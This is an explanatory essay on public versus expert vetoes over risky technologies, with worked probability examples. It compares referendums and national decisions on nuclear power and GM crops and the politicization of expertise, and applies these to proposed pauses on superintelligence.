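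Abiri's complaint about authority is more persuasive. Anthropic publishes its principles, but that does not make it accountable to the people they affect. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, makes a similar criticism of exercises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarizes her view that companies keep control of the agenda, that the public's input is only advisory, and that narrow samples and online-only formats fall short of established standards. The 2023 exercise fits her description, because it asked how a model should behave, not whether Anthropic should build a more dangerous one, and the company was free to disregard the answers.

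### Two vetoes on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, would give scientists and the public each a veto over the development of *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories call for a ban that would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

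To see the effect of two vetoes, suppose that scientists and the public judge independently, and that each group would agree to lift the ban 60% of the time if superintelligence were safe and 10% of the time if it were not.

| Who must agree | Ban ends if superintelligence is safe | Ban ends if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists alone | 60% | 10% |
| Scientists and the public | 36% | 1% |

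The public's veto cuts the chance of wrongly lifting the ban from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of wrongly keeping it in place from 40% to 64%. This is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be far worse than a long delay. In practice, scientists would probably influence the public, so the public's veto would add less protection than the table shows, and none if the public always followed the scientists.

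Under the Statement's rule, any deadlock keeps the ban in place, which favors people who want a ban. With the opposite default, development would continue until scientists agreed that it was dangerous and the public supported a ban. Experts now disagree too widely for a consensus either that development is safe or that it is dangerous, so it would stay illegal under the Statement and legal under the opposite rule. Choosing a default therefore means deciding whether it is worse to ban safe development or to allow dangerous development.

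The Statement also differs from Christiano's division, because "safe" is partly a value judgment. If the public would accept a 1% risk in return for new cures but most scientists would accept only 0.1%, the scientists could keep the ban in place even if everyone agreed on how large the risk was. To let citizens decide how much risk to accept, the rule would have to require an agreed estimate from scientists and leave the public to judge whether it was low enough.

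Someone would also have to define "strong" public support. *A systemic approach to deliberative democracy* (Mansbridge et al., 2012) describes a referendum in British Columbia in which 58% of voters backed a citizens' assembly's plan for a new electoral system. The plan failed because the government had required 60%. A legislature that enacted the Statement's conditions could repeal them by an ordinary majority, unless it put them in a constitution or a treaty.

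The choice among the four positions therefore depends partly on how they work in practice. Experts have a stronger claim to a veto if voters mostly did harm when they overrode them, and a weaker one if expert bodies tend to serve an industry or a party. Citizens and their representatives can set limits on risk only if public authorities can find out what developers know, and can deliberate only if they have enough time.

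## Democratic decisions against nuclear power and their results

Nuclear power has one of the longest histories of public rejection among technologies that most of their specialists considered safe enough. Since 1978, voters or parliaments in several European countries have kept a finished reactor shut, closed working ones or banned new ones. Economists have measured some of the consequences, so these decisions are useful evidence on whether experts should be able to overrule the public.

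| Country | Date | Decision | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | November 5, 1978 | Whether to allow nuclear power | 50.5% against | The finished plant never opened |
| Sweden | March 23, 1980 | Choice of three phase-out plans | 39.1%, 38.7% and 18.9% | Six reactors still run |
| Italy | November 8, 1987 | Repeal of three laws that helped nuclear power | 72% to 81% for repeal | All plants closed by 1990 |
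| Italy | June 12–13, 2011 | Repeal of a law allowing new plants | 94% for repeal | The government dropped its plans |
| Germany | June 30, 2011 | Parliamentary vote to close all plants by 2022 | 513 to 79 | The last three closed in April 2023 |
| Switzerland | May 21, 2017 | Energy law banning new plants | 58% in favor | Existing plants kept running |

### What the voters were asked

Austria's 1978 referendum is the clearest case of a public veto. Parliament had unanimously ordered a nuclear plant, and by 1978 the reactor at Zwentendorf was ready to start, having cost about €1.4 billion in today's money. Two years earlier the government had begun a campaign to teach citizens about the benefits and safety of nuclear power, but it backfired, setting off a public argument and then large demonstrations. Voters rejected the plant by 30,068 votes out of about 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky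 had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have been voting against him rather than the reactor. The margin was small enough that they could have decided the result.

Swedes voted on nuclear power a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options were phase-outs, which differed mainly in speed and in who would own the plants. Parliament then set a 2010 deadline, which a later government abandoned, and reactors still produce about 30% of Sweden's electricity. The 38.7% of voters who chose the fastest phase-out did not get what they wanted, although the result roughly suits anyone who chose the slowest because it was the closest option to keeping nuclear power.

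Italy's 1987 referendum, held the year after the Chernobyl disaster, had three questions on nuclear power. They concerned the government's power to choose sites over local objections, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state electricity company's part in nuclear projects abroad. None proposed closing a plant, but politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power altogether. In 2008 a new government called the exit from nuclear power a "terrible mistake" that had cost more than €50 billion, and it planned up to ten new reactors. Three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected that plan. That figure overstates how united Italians were, because a referendum of this kind fails unless half the electorate takes part, so many supporters of nuclear power had reason not to vote.

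Swiss voters treated existing nuclear plants differently from new ones. In November 2016, 54% rejected a proposal to close the existing plants early, and six months later 58% approved a law that banned new ones. Fear of radiation alone does not explain these results, because it would have led voters to support both measures.

### Germany's two commissions

Germany decided its nuclear policy without a referendum. In 2000, a center-left government agreed with the industry to limit the plants' lifetimes, and in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended them. After an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident on March 11, 2011, Merkel took the oldest reactors off the grid within days and sought advice from two commissions.

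The first was the Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical specialists. It had two months to assess how well Germany's 17 reactors could withstand events worse than they were designed for. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* summarizes its findings, which were fairly reassuring. A tsunami like Japan's could practically be ruled out, based on current knowledge. Every German plant had at least one more secure power supply than Fukushima and more emergency generators, at least two of them protected against external impacts. The commission did not find that older plants were uniformly weaker, since their owners had fitted some of them with additional emergency systems.

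The commission also acknowledged limits to its review. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, an American campaign group, attached an English translation of the commission's summary chapter to a letter to US regulators, *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011). According to that chapter, the commission had not yet reviewed whether the plants' design limits were correct. It assumed, without checking, that owners had made all the improvements regulators had already required. Proof was still needed that four of the older reactors could withstand the crash of even a small fighter jet. Most owners had supplied too little information to show whether their batteries could keep vital systems going through a power failure of ten hours or more. The commission recommended further analysis and improvements, not closure, although the letter presents its review as part of a sound technical basis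 for closing the plants.

The second body, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, had 17 members, including a sociologist, a philosopher, a cardinal, a trade union leader and the head of a chemical company. Merkel asked it what a responsible energy policy should be based on. Its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The commission wrote that "the risks of nuclear energy have not changed since Fukushima" but that people now perceived them differently, because the accident had happened in a high-tech country, nobody could say for weeks how far the damage would spread, and the tsunami had been larger than engineers had assumed possible.

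Its members disagreed about how to judge the risk of a nuclear disaster. Some held that such a disaster is so far-reaching and so hard to calculate that nobody may weigh it against other harms. Others wanted to compare nuclear power with coal, wind and other energy sources, considering both the damage and its probability. Both groups agreed that people can be rational without ranking options by expected loss, so a society may treat one huge disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total harm. They also agreed that Germany could replace its reactors with less risky sources, so both could support closing them.

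The two reports are compatible, because one assessed a risk and the other considered whether to accept it. It is therefore hard to describe the German exit as overriding the experts. Nobody had asked the engineers whether to close the plants, and the panel Merkel asked, which was made up of eminent people rather than ordinary citizens, told her to close them.

But the second camp's agreement depended on a forecast of what would replace the reactors. The Ethics Commission warned that Germany could not simply burn more fossil fuel or buy nuclear electricity from its neighbors. It also thought the temporary shutdown had shown that Germany could do without 8.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Even strong moral arguments against nuclear power could not show whether cleaner sources would fill the gap, because that depended on power markets.

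### What the closures cost

The best-known study of the results is *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha. They used hourly data on power plants to train a machine learning model to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions, such as the level of demand. They then used the model to estimate which plants would have run less if the closed reactors had still been operating.

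They found that coal plants and imports made up most of the lost output, so the replacement was in large part the kind the Ethics Commission had warned against. They put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost is the value they place on deaths from air pollution. In a 2019 working paper, they had estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion. The total fell considerably before the study appeared in a journal, but it is still large.

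*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if Germany had not closed its reactors, fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6% of its electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9%, and the average carbon intensity of its grid would have been 48% lower. These figures depend heavily on what else Germany would have done. If keeping the reactors had led it to build fewer wind turbines, both reductions would have been smaller.

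*Nuclear phase-out* describes an earlier study in which Knopf and colleagues modeled the cheapest way to meet demand over time. The study suggested that running the plants until 2038 would have avoided 45 to 70 million tons of carbon dioxide, and that closing them in 2015 rather than 2020 or 2022 would have added 64 million. The paper also cites a warning by Renn and Marshall that leaving nuclear power before securing enough renewable energy may raise emissions. Ortwin Renn had been a member of the Ethics Commission.

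In Japan, the main harm came through higher electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, examines what happened after the country's reactors stopped and utilities bought fossil fuel instead. It compares regions, because prices rose more in those that had relied more on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold about 28% of Japan's population.

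Neidell and colleagues count 1,362 deaths from the accident, of which 1,232 came from the evacuation and 130 are projected from radiation. They attribute slightly fewer deaths in the cities they studied to the halt in nuclear production. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national toll of the halt would be about 4,600, more than three times that of the accident. They conclude that stopping nuclear production has contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

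This finding is weak evidence about voters, because Japan never held a national vote on the shutdown. Reactors closed for inspection one after another, and the authorities did not let them restart. The comparison also counts only deaths and leaves out the well over 100,000 people who had to leave their homes. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, itself a precaution, so the study partly compares one precaution with another. The government could have reduced the harm from higher prices by helping people pay for heating.

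Neither study could measure the harms that a shutdown is meant to prevent. Germany had no nuclear accident in the years that Jarvis and colleagues examined, and it would probably have had none with the reactors running, so a few years of data cannot show the benefit of avoiding one. That benefit has to be estimated from an assumed probability and an assumed cost. The same is true of long-lived waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, though closing a German reactor early does little about either, because the country already has decades' worth of waste to bury and has no weapons program. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the benefits of the phase-out would exceed its costs only if policymakers significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

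### Were the voters right to distrust the estimates?

Experts have underestimated the danger before. In 1975 a landmark American study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor operates. By the end of 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered major meltdowns, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the estimated rate. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives one per 4,800, still about four times the estimate. The comparison is rough because the study considered only two American plants and Chernobyl's design was much more dangerous, but the error was in the direction opponents of nuclear power had feared.

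Germany's Federal Environment Ministry reports that the Fukushima plant's design was inadequate for a tsunami that the existing literature suggested would occur about once in 1,000 years. The chance of at least one such wave during a reactor's 40 years of operation is about 4%, so this accident did not require extraordinary bad luck either.

Nobody had fixed this, partly for political reasons. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, whose ten members included a seismologist, two doctors, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident, and which held 900 hours of hearings. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) quotes the commission's conclusion that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO," the company that ran the plant, and reports that the commission considered the direct causes foreseeable.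 According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between the regulator and the company as "regulatory capture." A Japanese citizen who distrusted official assurances before 2011 would have been right to do so, even without understanding reactors, because judging whether a regulator is independent does not require knowledge of nuclear physics.

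The annual cost of closing German reactors, €3 billion to €8 billion, comes to €300 million to €800 million for each of the ten that Germany had closed by the end of 2017. Four reactors, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, have released large amounts of radiation, which is about one for every 3,600 reactor-years. If we use that historical rate instead of the experts' estimates, closing a reactor would be worthwhile on expected cost only if an accident did at least €1.1 trillion of damage, or €2.9 trillion on the higher cost estimate. The Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima was ¥21.5 trillion, or roughly €175 billion, for all three reactors together.

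So even voters who were right to distrust the experts would have needed to give a nuclear disaster at least six times the weight of its official cost. The Ethics Commission thought it reasonable to give disasters extra weight, and official figures leave out some of what people lose when they can't go home. A citizen could defend a factor of six, but it would be harder to do so without knowing that closing reactors would lead to several hundred deaths a year from coal smoke. The German debate in 2011 was mostly about reactors.

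The voters' decisions look much better when judged by the cost of building plants. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor started regular operation in 2023, about 14 years late, and cost around €11 billion instead of the planned €3 billion. France's Flamanville 3 was 12 years late and cost about four times its original budget. Italians who voted against ten new reactors in 2011 may well have saved money, whatever their views on radiation. This argument doesn't apply to Austria, where the plant was already built, or to Germany, where most of the construction money had long since been spent.

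### Why countries changed their minds

Several governments have since moved back towards nuclear power. Sweden changed its energy target in 2023 from fully renewable to fossil-free electricity, which leaves room for reactors. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal a 2003 law that would have closed every plant by 2025. That year Italy's cabinet approved a bill to permit new reactors, and in August the Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban voters had approved in 2017. Austria has kept its ban, which parliament reaffirmed unanimously in 1997.

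Taiwan's voters have shifted between supporting and opposing nuclear power. In 2018, 59% voted to remove the legal deadline for ending it, but in 2021, 53% voted against finishing a fourth plant. The last reactor closed in May 2025, and that August voters decided whether the Maanshan plant should operate again if the authorities confirmed that it was safe. Specialists would judge safety and citizens would decide whether they wanted the plant, much as Christiano would divide the work. About 74% voted yes, but the proposal failed because its 4.3 million supporters fell short of the required quarter of the electorate, about 5 million. As with the ban on superintelligence, the result depended more on which option was the default than on which had more support.

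Later majorities can disagree with earlier ones without either being mistaken, and much of what changed minds was new. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas expensive and unreliable, and cutting carbon emissions is far more urgent than it was in 1978 or 1987. Austrians could not have known that Chernobyl would seem to vindicate them eight years after their vote, or that research in the 1990s would show fine particles from burning coal to be much deadlier than people had assumed. The findings about coal are the main reason their vote looks worse now than it did then.

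Germany had less of an excuse in 2011. Its leaders knew about both climate change and air pollution, and their own ethics panel had told them not to replace reactors with fossil fuel. Their mistake was arguably to close reactors before coal plants. Germany could have saved many lives by closing the coal plants first, and still phased out both. Critics of democracy would have to show that an expert council would have insisted on this order. A council of reactor specialists might have, but its members would also have had an interest in keeping reactors open, and Japan had relied on such specialists to keep Fukushima safe.

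Some of these decisions were much easier to reverse than others. Belgium could change course because it still had reactors to keep running, and Switzerland can lift its ban on new plants while the old ones operate. Germany has been dismantling its reactors, so a new parliamentary majority could repeal the 2011 law quickly and the country could still wait a decade or more for nuclear electricity.

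## Democratic restrictions on genetically modified crops and their results

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Most of those grown today either resist insects, because they carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), or survive a herbicide that farmers spray on weeds. European governments and voters have restricted GM crops since the late 1990s. The crops have caused no disaster comparable to Chernobyl, and the main reviews of their safety have been reassuring, so they are a harder case than nuclear power for anyone who thinks the public should be able to overrule experts.

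### What the safety reviews found

The best-known review, the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale posed different risks to human health from conventionally bred ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are inherently hard to detect. It also found that Bt crops had generally reduced yield losses and insecticide use on small and large farms, and that farms that planted them tended to have a greater variety of insects.

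The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* covers 50 projects from 2001 to 2010, which received €200 million from the EU. The report concluded that there was no scientific evidence associating GM organisms with higher risks to the environment or food safety than conventional ones (Farm Progress, 2010). The Commission was not neutral, since it had been pressing reluctant governments to accept GM products, but the American committee later reached much the same view.

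Both reviews appeared after Europe had established its policy. Governments had less evidence in 1998, but they did have some. The Commission had been funding safety research since 1985, according to CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects*.

### The moratorium and the national bans

The EU approved no new GM crops or foods from late 1998 until May 2004. Approvals depended on national governments, and many of them refused to cooperate, which created a moratorium without a law. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. According to edie's *EU*, a news report from the time, the ministers cited both the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a possible danger without waiting for proof, and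 the need to restore public confidence. Six other governments said they would approve only products shown to have no adverse effects, a standard that, read literally, no crop could meet.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization. According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay, and so had the handling of 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also ruled against national bans on products that the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on adequate risk assessments. But it rejected the claim that the moratorium itself broke the rules on scientific evidence. Howse and Horn (2009) describe the moratorium as a political decision to wait for stricter regulation. Under the panel's reasoning, governments could wait only if they did not take too long, and a country whose citizens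 simply didn't want GM crops had no obvious legal way to refuse them.

The moratorium had ended by the time of the ruling, although governments had not changed their minds. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that they could not agree on an insect-resistant sweet corn, so the decision passed to the Commission, which approved it for food use. A year later the Commission asked ministers to lift the national bans, and 22 of the 25 governments refused, according to LabOnline's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*.

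In 2015 the EU resolved the conflict by separating the question of whether a crop is safe from the question of whether a country should grow it. Under Directive 2015/412, experts at the EU's food safety agency still assess whether a crop is safe to grow, but a country may refuse to grow it for other reasons, such as farm policy, land use or economic effects. By October of that year, 17 countries and four regions had asked for exemptions. The law comes close to Christiano's division of labor between experts and citizens. It also made governments more honest, since they no longer had to present political objections as scientific ones.

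### Asking the public in Britain and Switzerland

The British government sponsored a national debate, GM Nation?, in the summer of 2003. It included more than 600 public meetings and drew about 37,000 feedback forms, most of them hostile to GM crops. Because anyone could attend, and committed opponents had the most reason to, the organizers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and gave them two weeks to learn about it. According to the debate's final report, these people became more willing to accept that GM crops might help poor countries, but their worries about the risks hardened.

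Field trials published that autumn partly supported worries about GM crops. Fields of herbicide-tolerant beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds than conventional fields because the herbicide worked so well, and therefore fewer bees and butterflies. GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize. In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize but opposed the beet and rape. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the government's conditions made it uneconomic.

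In a November 2005 referendum, 55.7% of Swiss voters, and a majority in all 26 cantons, backed a five-year ban on GM crops in farming. Swissinfo's *Swiss back GM moratorium and Sunday shopping* reports that the government, business and the main right-wing parties had opposed the ban, and that campaigners for it said they wanted more time to consider the risks.

The government used that time to commission some 30 research projects, which examined the benefits and risks of GM plants between 2007 and 2011. The researchers concluded that the plants posed little danger to health or the environment but offered farmers almost no benefit at the time, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*. Parliament has nevertheless kept extending the ban, most recently to the end of 2030, so a five-year pause will have lasted at least 25 years. The low benefits help explain the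 extensions, because the Swiss had little to lose by waiting. They also gave up less because the ban covers neither field trials nor the sale of GM food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

### What the restrictions cost

Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, combined the results of 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. Insect-resistant crops accounted for most of the benefit, and farmers in developing countries gained more than those in rich countries.

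European farmers probably gave up much less than these averages suggest. Many already had effective pesticides, and some had few of the pests that Bt crops resist. Farmers who adopt a new seed early may also be more skilled than their neighbors, so studies that compare the two could overstate the seed's effect. The National Academies found no clear sign in national figures that GM crops had made American yields grow faster than before.

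The largest claimed harm is to people outside Europe. In 2000, scientists in Switzerland and Germany announced Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, many of whom die. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the rice.

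That estimate assumes the rice could have been in use from 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that plant breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded as well as ordinary rice, and that opponents were therefore not the main cause of the delay. Opponents did cause the latest delay. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in 2021, but Greenpeace and a farmers' network went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about safety. Judges made that decision rather than voters or legislators, so it is better evidence about precautionary law than about democracy.

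### Ignorance or distrust?

*Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019) lends some support to Brennan's argument that voters are too ignorant to decide. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked more than 2,000 adults in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them with true-or-false questions about science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the higher they rated their own understanding and the worse they did on the test. The same pattern appeared for gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering, but not for climate change.

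The result casts serious doubt on the idea that strong opposition reflects a close study of the science. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the wider public's concerns, since most people with doubts about GM food were not extreme opponents. The test also covered only one kind of relevant knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that ordinary tomatoes contain genes may still know a good deal about how food companies behave.

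In *Creating Public Alienation* (2001), the British sociologist Brian Wynne argues that officials treated opposition to GM crops as a mistake about risk and dismissed any remaining objections as emotion or private ethics. Wynne and colleagues had held 55 focus groups in five European countries. Participants knew little genetics, but most did not demand zero risk. They asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit, and who would be responsible if something unforeseen happened. Many remembered that British officials had insisted beef was safe until 1996, when the government acknowledged that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. They were judging the institutions that would own and regulate the crops, and a review of toxicity studies could not reassure them about those institutions.

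Wynne's account fits the British debate, in which well-informed participants stayed worried. It also resembles the case of Fukushima, where citizens could judge the regulator without understanding reactors. But it does not explain everything. Focus groups are small, and researchers have to interpret what participants say. Swissinfo's *Swiss consumers side with GM opponents* reports that both camps attributed the result of the Swiss vote to the bad image of GM products. That image can come from false beliefs as well as from distrust.

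Golden Rice is a useful test because ownership was much less of an issue. Public institutes developed it, and its inventors arranged for poor farmers to use it without paying license fees. Campaigners still opposed it, some because they feared it would open the way for commercial GM crops. If distrust of companies was the problem, stricter rules on patents and liability would have addressed it more directly than blocking a publicly owned crop.

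### New rules for gene-edited plants

European law is moving closer to the experts' view, at least for newer techniques. *Gene editing* makes targeted changes to a plant's DNA, often without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM rules covered gene-edited plants. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to Regulation 2026/1388, which Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades.

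The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarizes the new system. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from most of the GM rules. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, still need a risk assessment and authorization. The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but the old rules continue until it applies on July 17, 2028.

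Parts of the regulation address the concerns Wynne described. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that made GM crops a large business, cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. Applicants must declare relevant patents, and an expert group will study how patents affect access to the plants. Organic farmers may not use either category. But countries keep the right to ban cultivation only for category 2 plants, and category 1 labels will appear on seed bags rather than on food, so shoppers who want to avoid gene-edited food will have to buy organic.

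Slovakia has asked the EU's highest court to strike down the regulation, and a group that includes German organic plant breeders has brought a separate case, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, a report by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops. Announcing the Slovak case, Prime Minister Robert Fico said he was worried about what modified food could do to people's health and that "once again it is only about business," Týden's *Fico* (2026) reports in Czech. Evidence about health can address Fico's first complaint, but the second is about who gains and needs a different answer.

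Switzerland may end up with stricter rules on gene-edited plants than its neighbors. According to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*, a draft law would require a risk assessment for every such plant and would let consumers recognize the products.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear power and GM crops are the obvious precedents for a public that wants to slow AI, but AI differs from both in important ways.

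| | Nuclear power | GM crops | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Mostly considered it safe enough | Broad agreement on the safety of approved crops | Deeply divided |
| Worst harm widely feared | A large region contaminated for decades | Lasting damage to health or ecosystems | Human extinction or loss of control |
| Experts whom restrictions overrule | Mostly the less worried | Mostly the less worried | Some, while others would welcome them |

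Fernbach and colleagues could score people's answers because scientists agree on basic genetics. Nobody could write a similar test on whether advanced AI will escape human control, because specialists would dispute the answers. A voter who wants to stop a large training run may be rejecting some experts' advice and following others', so the charge of ignoring the science is much weaker than it was for GM food.

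Governments could end Europe's moratorium on GM crops when they chose, so its costs are a poor guide to policy on AI, where the danger may be global and irreversible. But a national ban also achieves less for AI than for GM crops. Swiss voters could keep GM crops out of Swiss fields whatever American farmers planted, while a Swiss ban on advanced AI would not protect people in Switzerland from a dangerous system built in California or China.

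In both historical cases, a cautious public overruled experts who were less worried. Neither case shows what happens when voters or legislators approve something most specialists consider too dangerous, which is when an expert veto over AI would matter most. So the high cost of closing German reactors is an argument against letting the public forbid things too readily, but it doesn't support creating an expert council that could stop a training run.

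Two cases are also too few to show how often experts are right when they call a technology safe enough. If they were disastrously wrong one time in five, two technologies chosen at random would still both escape disaster 64% of the time. And these two weren't chosen at random. People remember them because the public's refusal was controversial, and it was controversial largely because the technology seemed to work elsewhere. A ban that prevented a disaster would cause much less argument, since nobody would have seen the disaster.

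A restriction can harm people who had no say in it, such as those who breathe smoke from coal plants. A temporary ban can also outlast the uncertainty that justified it, as Switzerland's ban on genetically modified crops has. A legislature that paused AI development could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would end the pause and who would judge that evidence.

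## What happens when expertise becomes partisan

A law that lets experts decide when the evidence is good enough to end a pause on AI will work only if supporters and opponents of the pause both accept those experts. Either side may reject them if expertise has become *politicized*, meaning that party or faction has come to influence who trusts experts, which experts are appointed, or what they find. The public, the experts and the government can each start this process.

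### How people decide who is an expert

Most people can't check a scientist's work, so they have to judge the scientist instead. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) tested whether people do this by looking for someone who shares their values. *Cultural cognition* is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values. About 1,500 American adults read profiles of fictional scientists with excellent credentials and their views on climate change, nuclear waste or laws on carrying concealed guns. Some participants read that a scientist thought the risk was high, and others read that the same scientist thought it was low.

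When the scientist described climate change as an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to consider him an expert. When the same scientist, with the same credentials, described the evidence as unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to consider him an expert.

People still give expert opinion some weight. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reply to Kahan that telling people how many climate scientists agree changes their beliefs about the climate and indirectly increases their support for action. But experts have no such agreement on catastrophic AI risk, so people on either side can find a distinguished researcher who shares their view.

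### Advocacy in the name of science

Experts can also lose trust through their own conduct. In *Stealth Issue Advocacy*, Pielke (2010) argues that stealth advocacy, in which scientists pass off a political agenda as science, leads people to see scientific advice as ordinary politics. His example is Jane Lubchenco, who then ran the US agency for weather and ocean science. She said the agency's role was to inform people about climate change, not to convince them, but she also complained of an organized effort to confuse the public. Pielke thought she was obviously trying to convince people.

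The example is not very persuasive, because wanting people to believe a well-supported finding is different from wanting a particular law. A better one would be an AI evaluator who announces that a model is "too dangerous to release" as if that were a test result. Opponents who notice the value judgment may dismiss the test along with it.

### When governments choose the experts

In 2009 Britain's Labour government dismissed David Nutt, who chaired its advisory council on drugs, after he said that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines. Kennedy said this would restore public confidence, but it could easily reduce confidence among people who don't trust him to choose the replacements.

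Their distrust can be rational. Suppose that half of all new AI models are safe, and that an independent panel approves 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. A model that the panel approves is then about 82% likely to be safe. If a minister appoints a friendlier panel that approves 95% of safe models and 85% of dangerous ones, the figure falls to 53%, barely above the 50% likelihood without a panel. Citizens who only suspect that the minister has done this will also trust the panel's approval less, even if its members are honest.

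### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an online experiment, run with 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021, on how the endorsement affected trust. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, with a screenshot from *Nature*'s website. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and US scientists, and offered them articles about vaccines and new COVID variants from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a medical center) and news sites.

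The analysis covers the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Trump. Changes in trust are in standard deviations.

| Effect of reading about the endorsement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
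| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Share requesting *Nature*'s article | Down 14.2 points, from 37.1% | No significant change, from 56.4% |

A fall of 0.85 standard deviations is roughly a drop from the 50th percentile to the 20th. The effect on trust in scientists generally was much smaller, about a drop from the 50th percentile to the 44th or 45th. In this experiment, the endorsement reduced readership of *Nature*'s vaccine information but had little or no effect on what participants thought of the two candidates. It also had no significant effect on beliefs about climate change.

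Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one. This suggests that the first group lost trust because they learned something new about the journal. If the message had only put people in a partisan mood, it should have affected both groups about equally.

Zhang points out that the experiment shows how the endorsement can affect people who read about it, but doesn't measure its effect on the country, where many people may never have heard of it. The experiment also measured trust only once, so the effect may have faded. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists in general.

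### New names for two AI institutes

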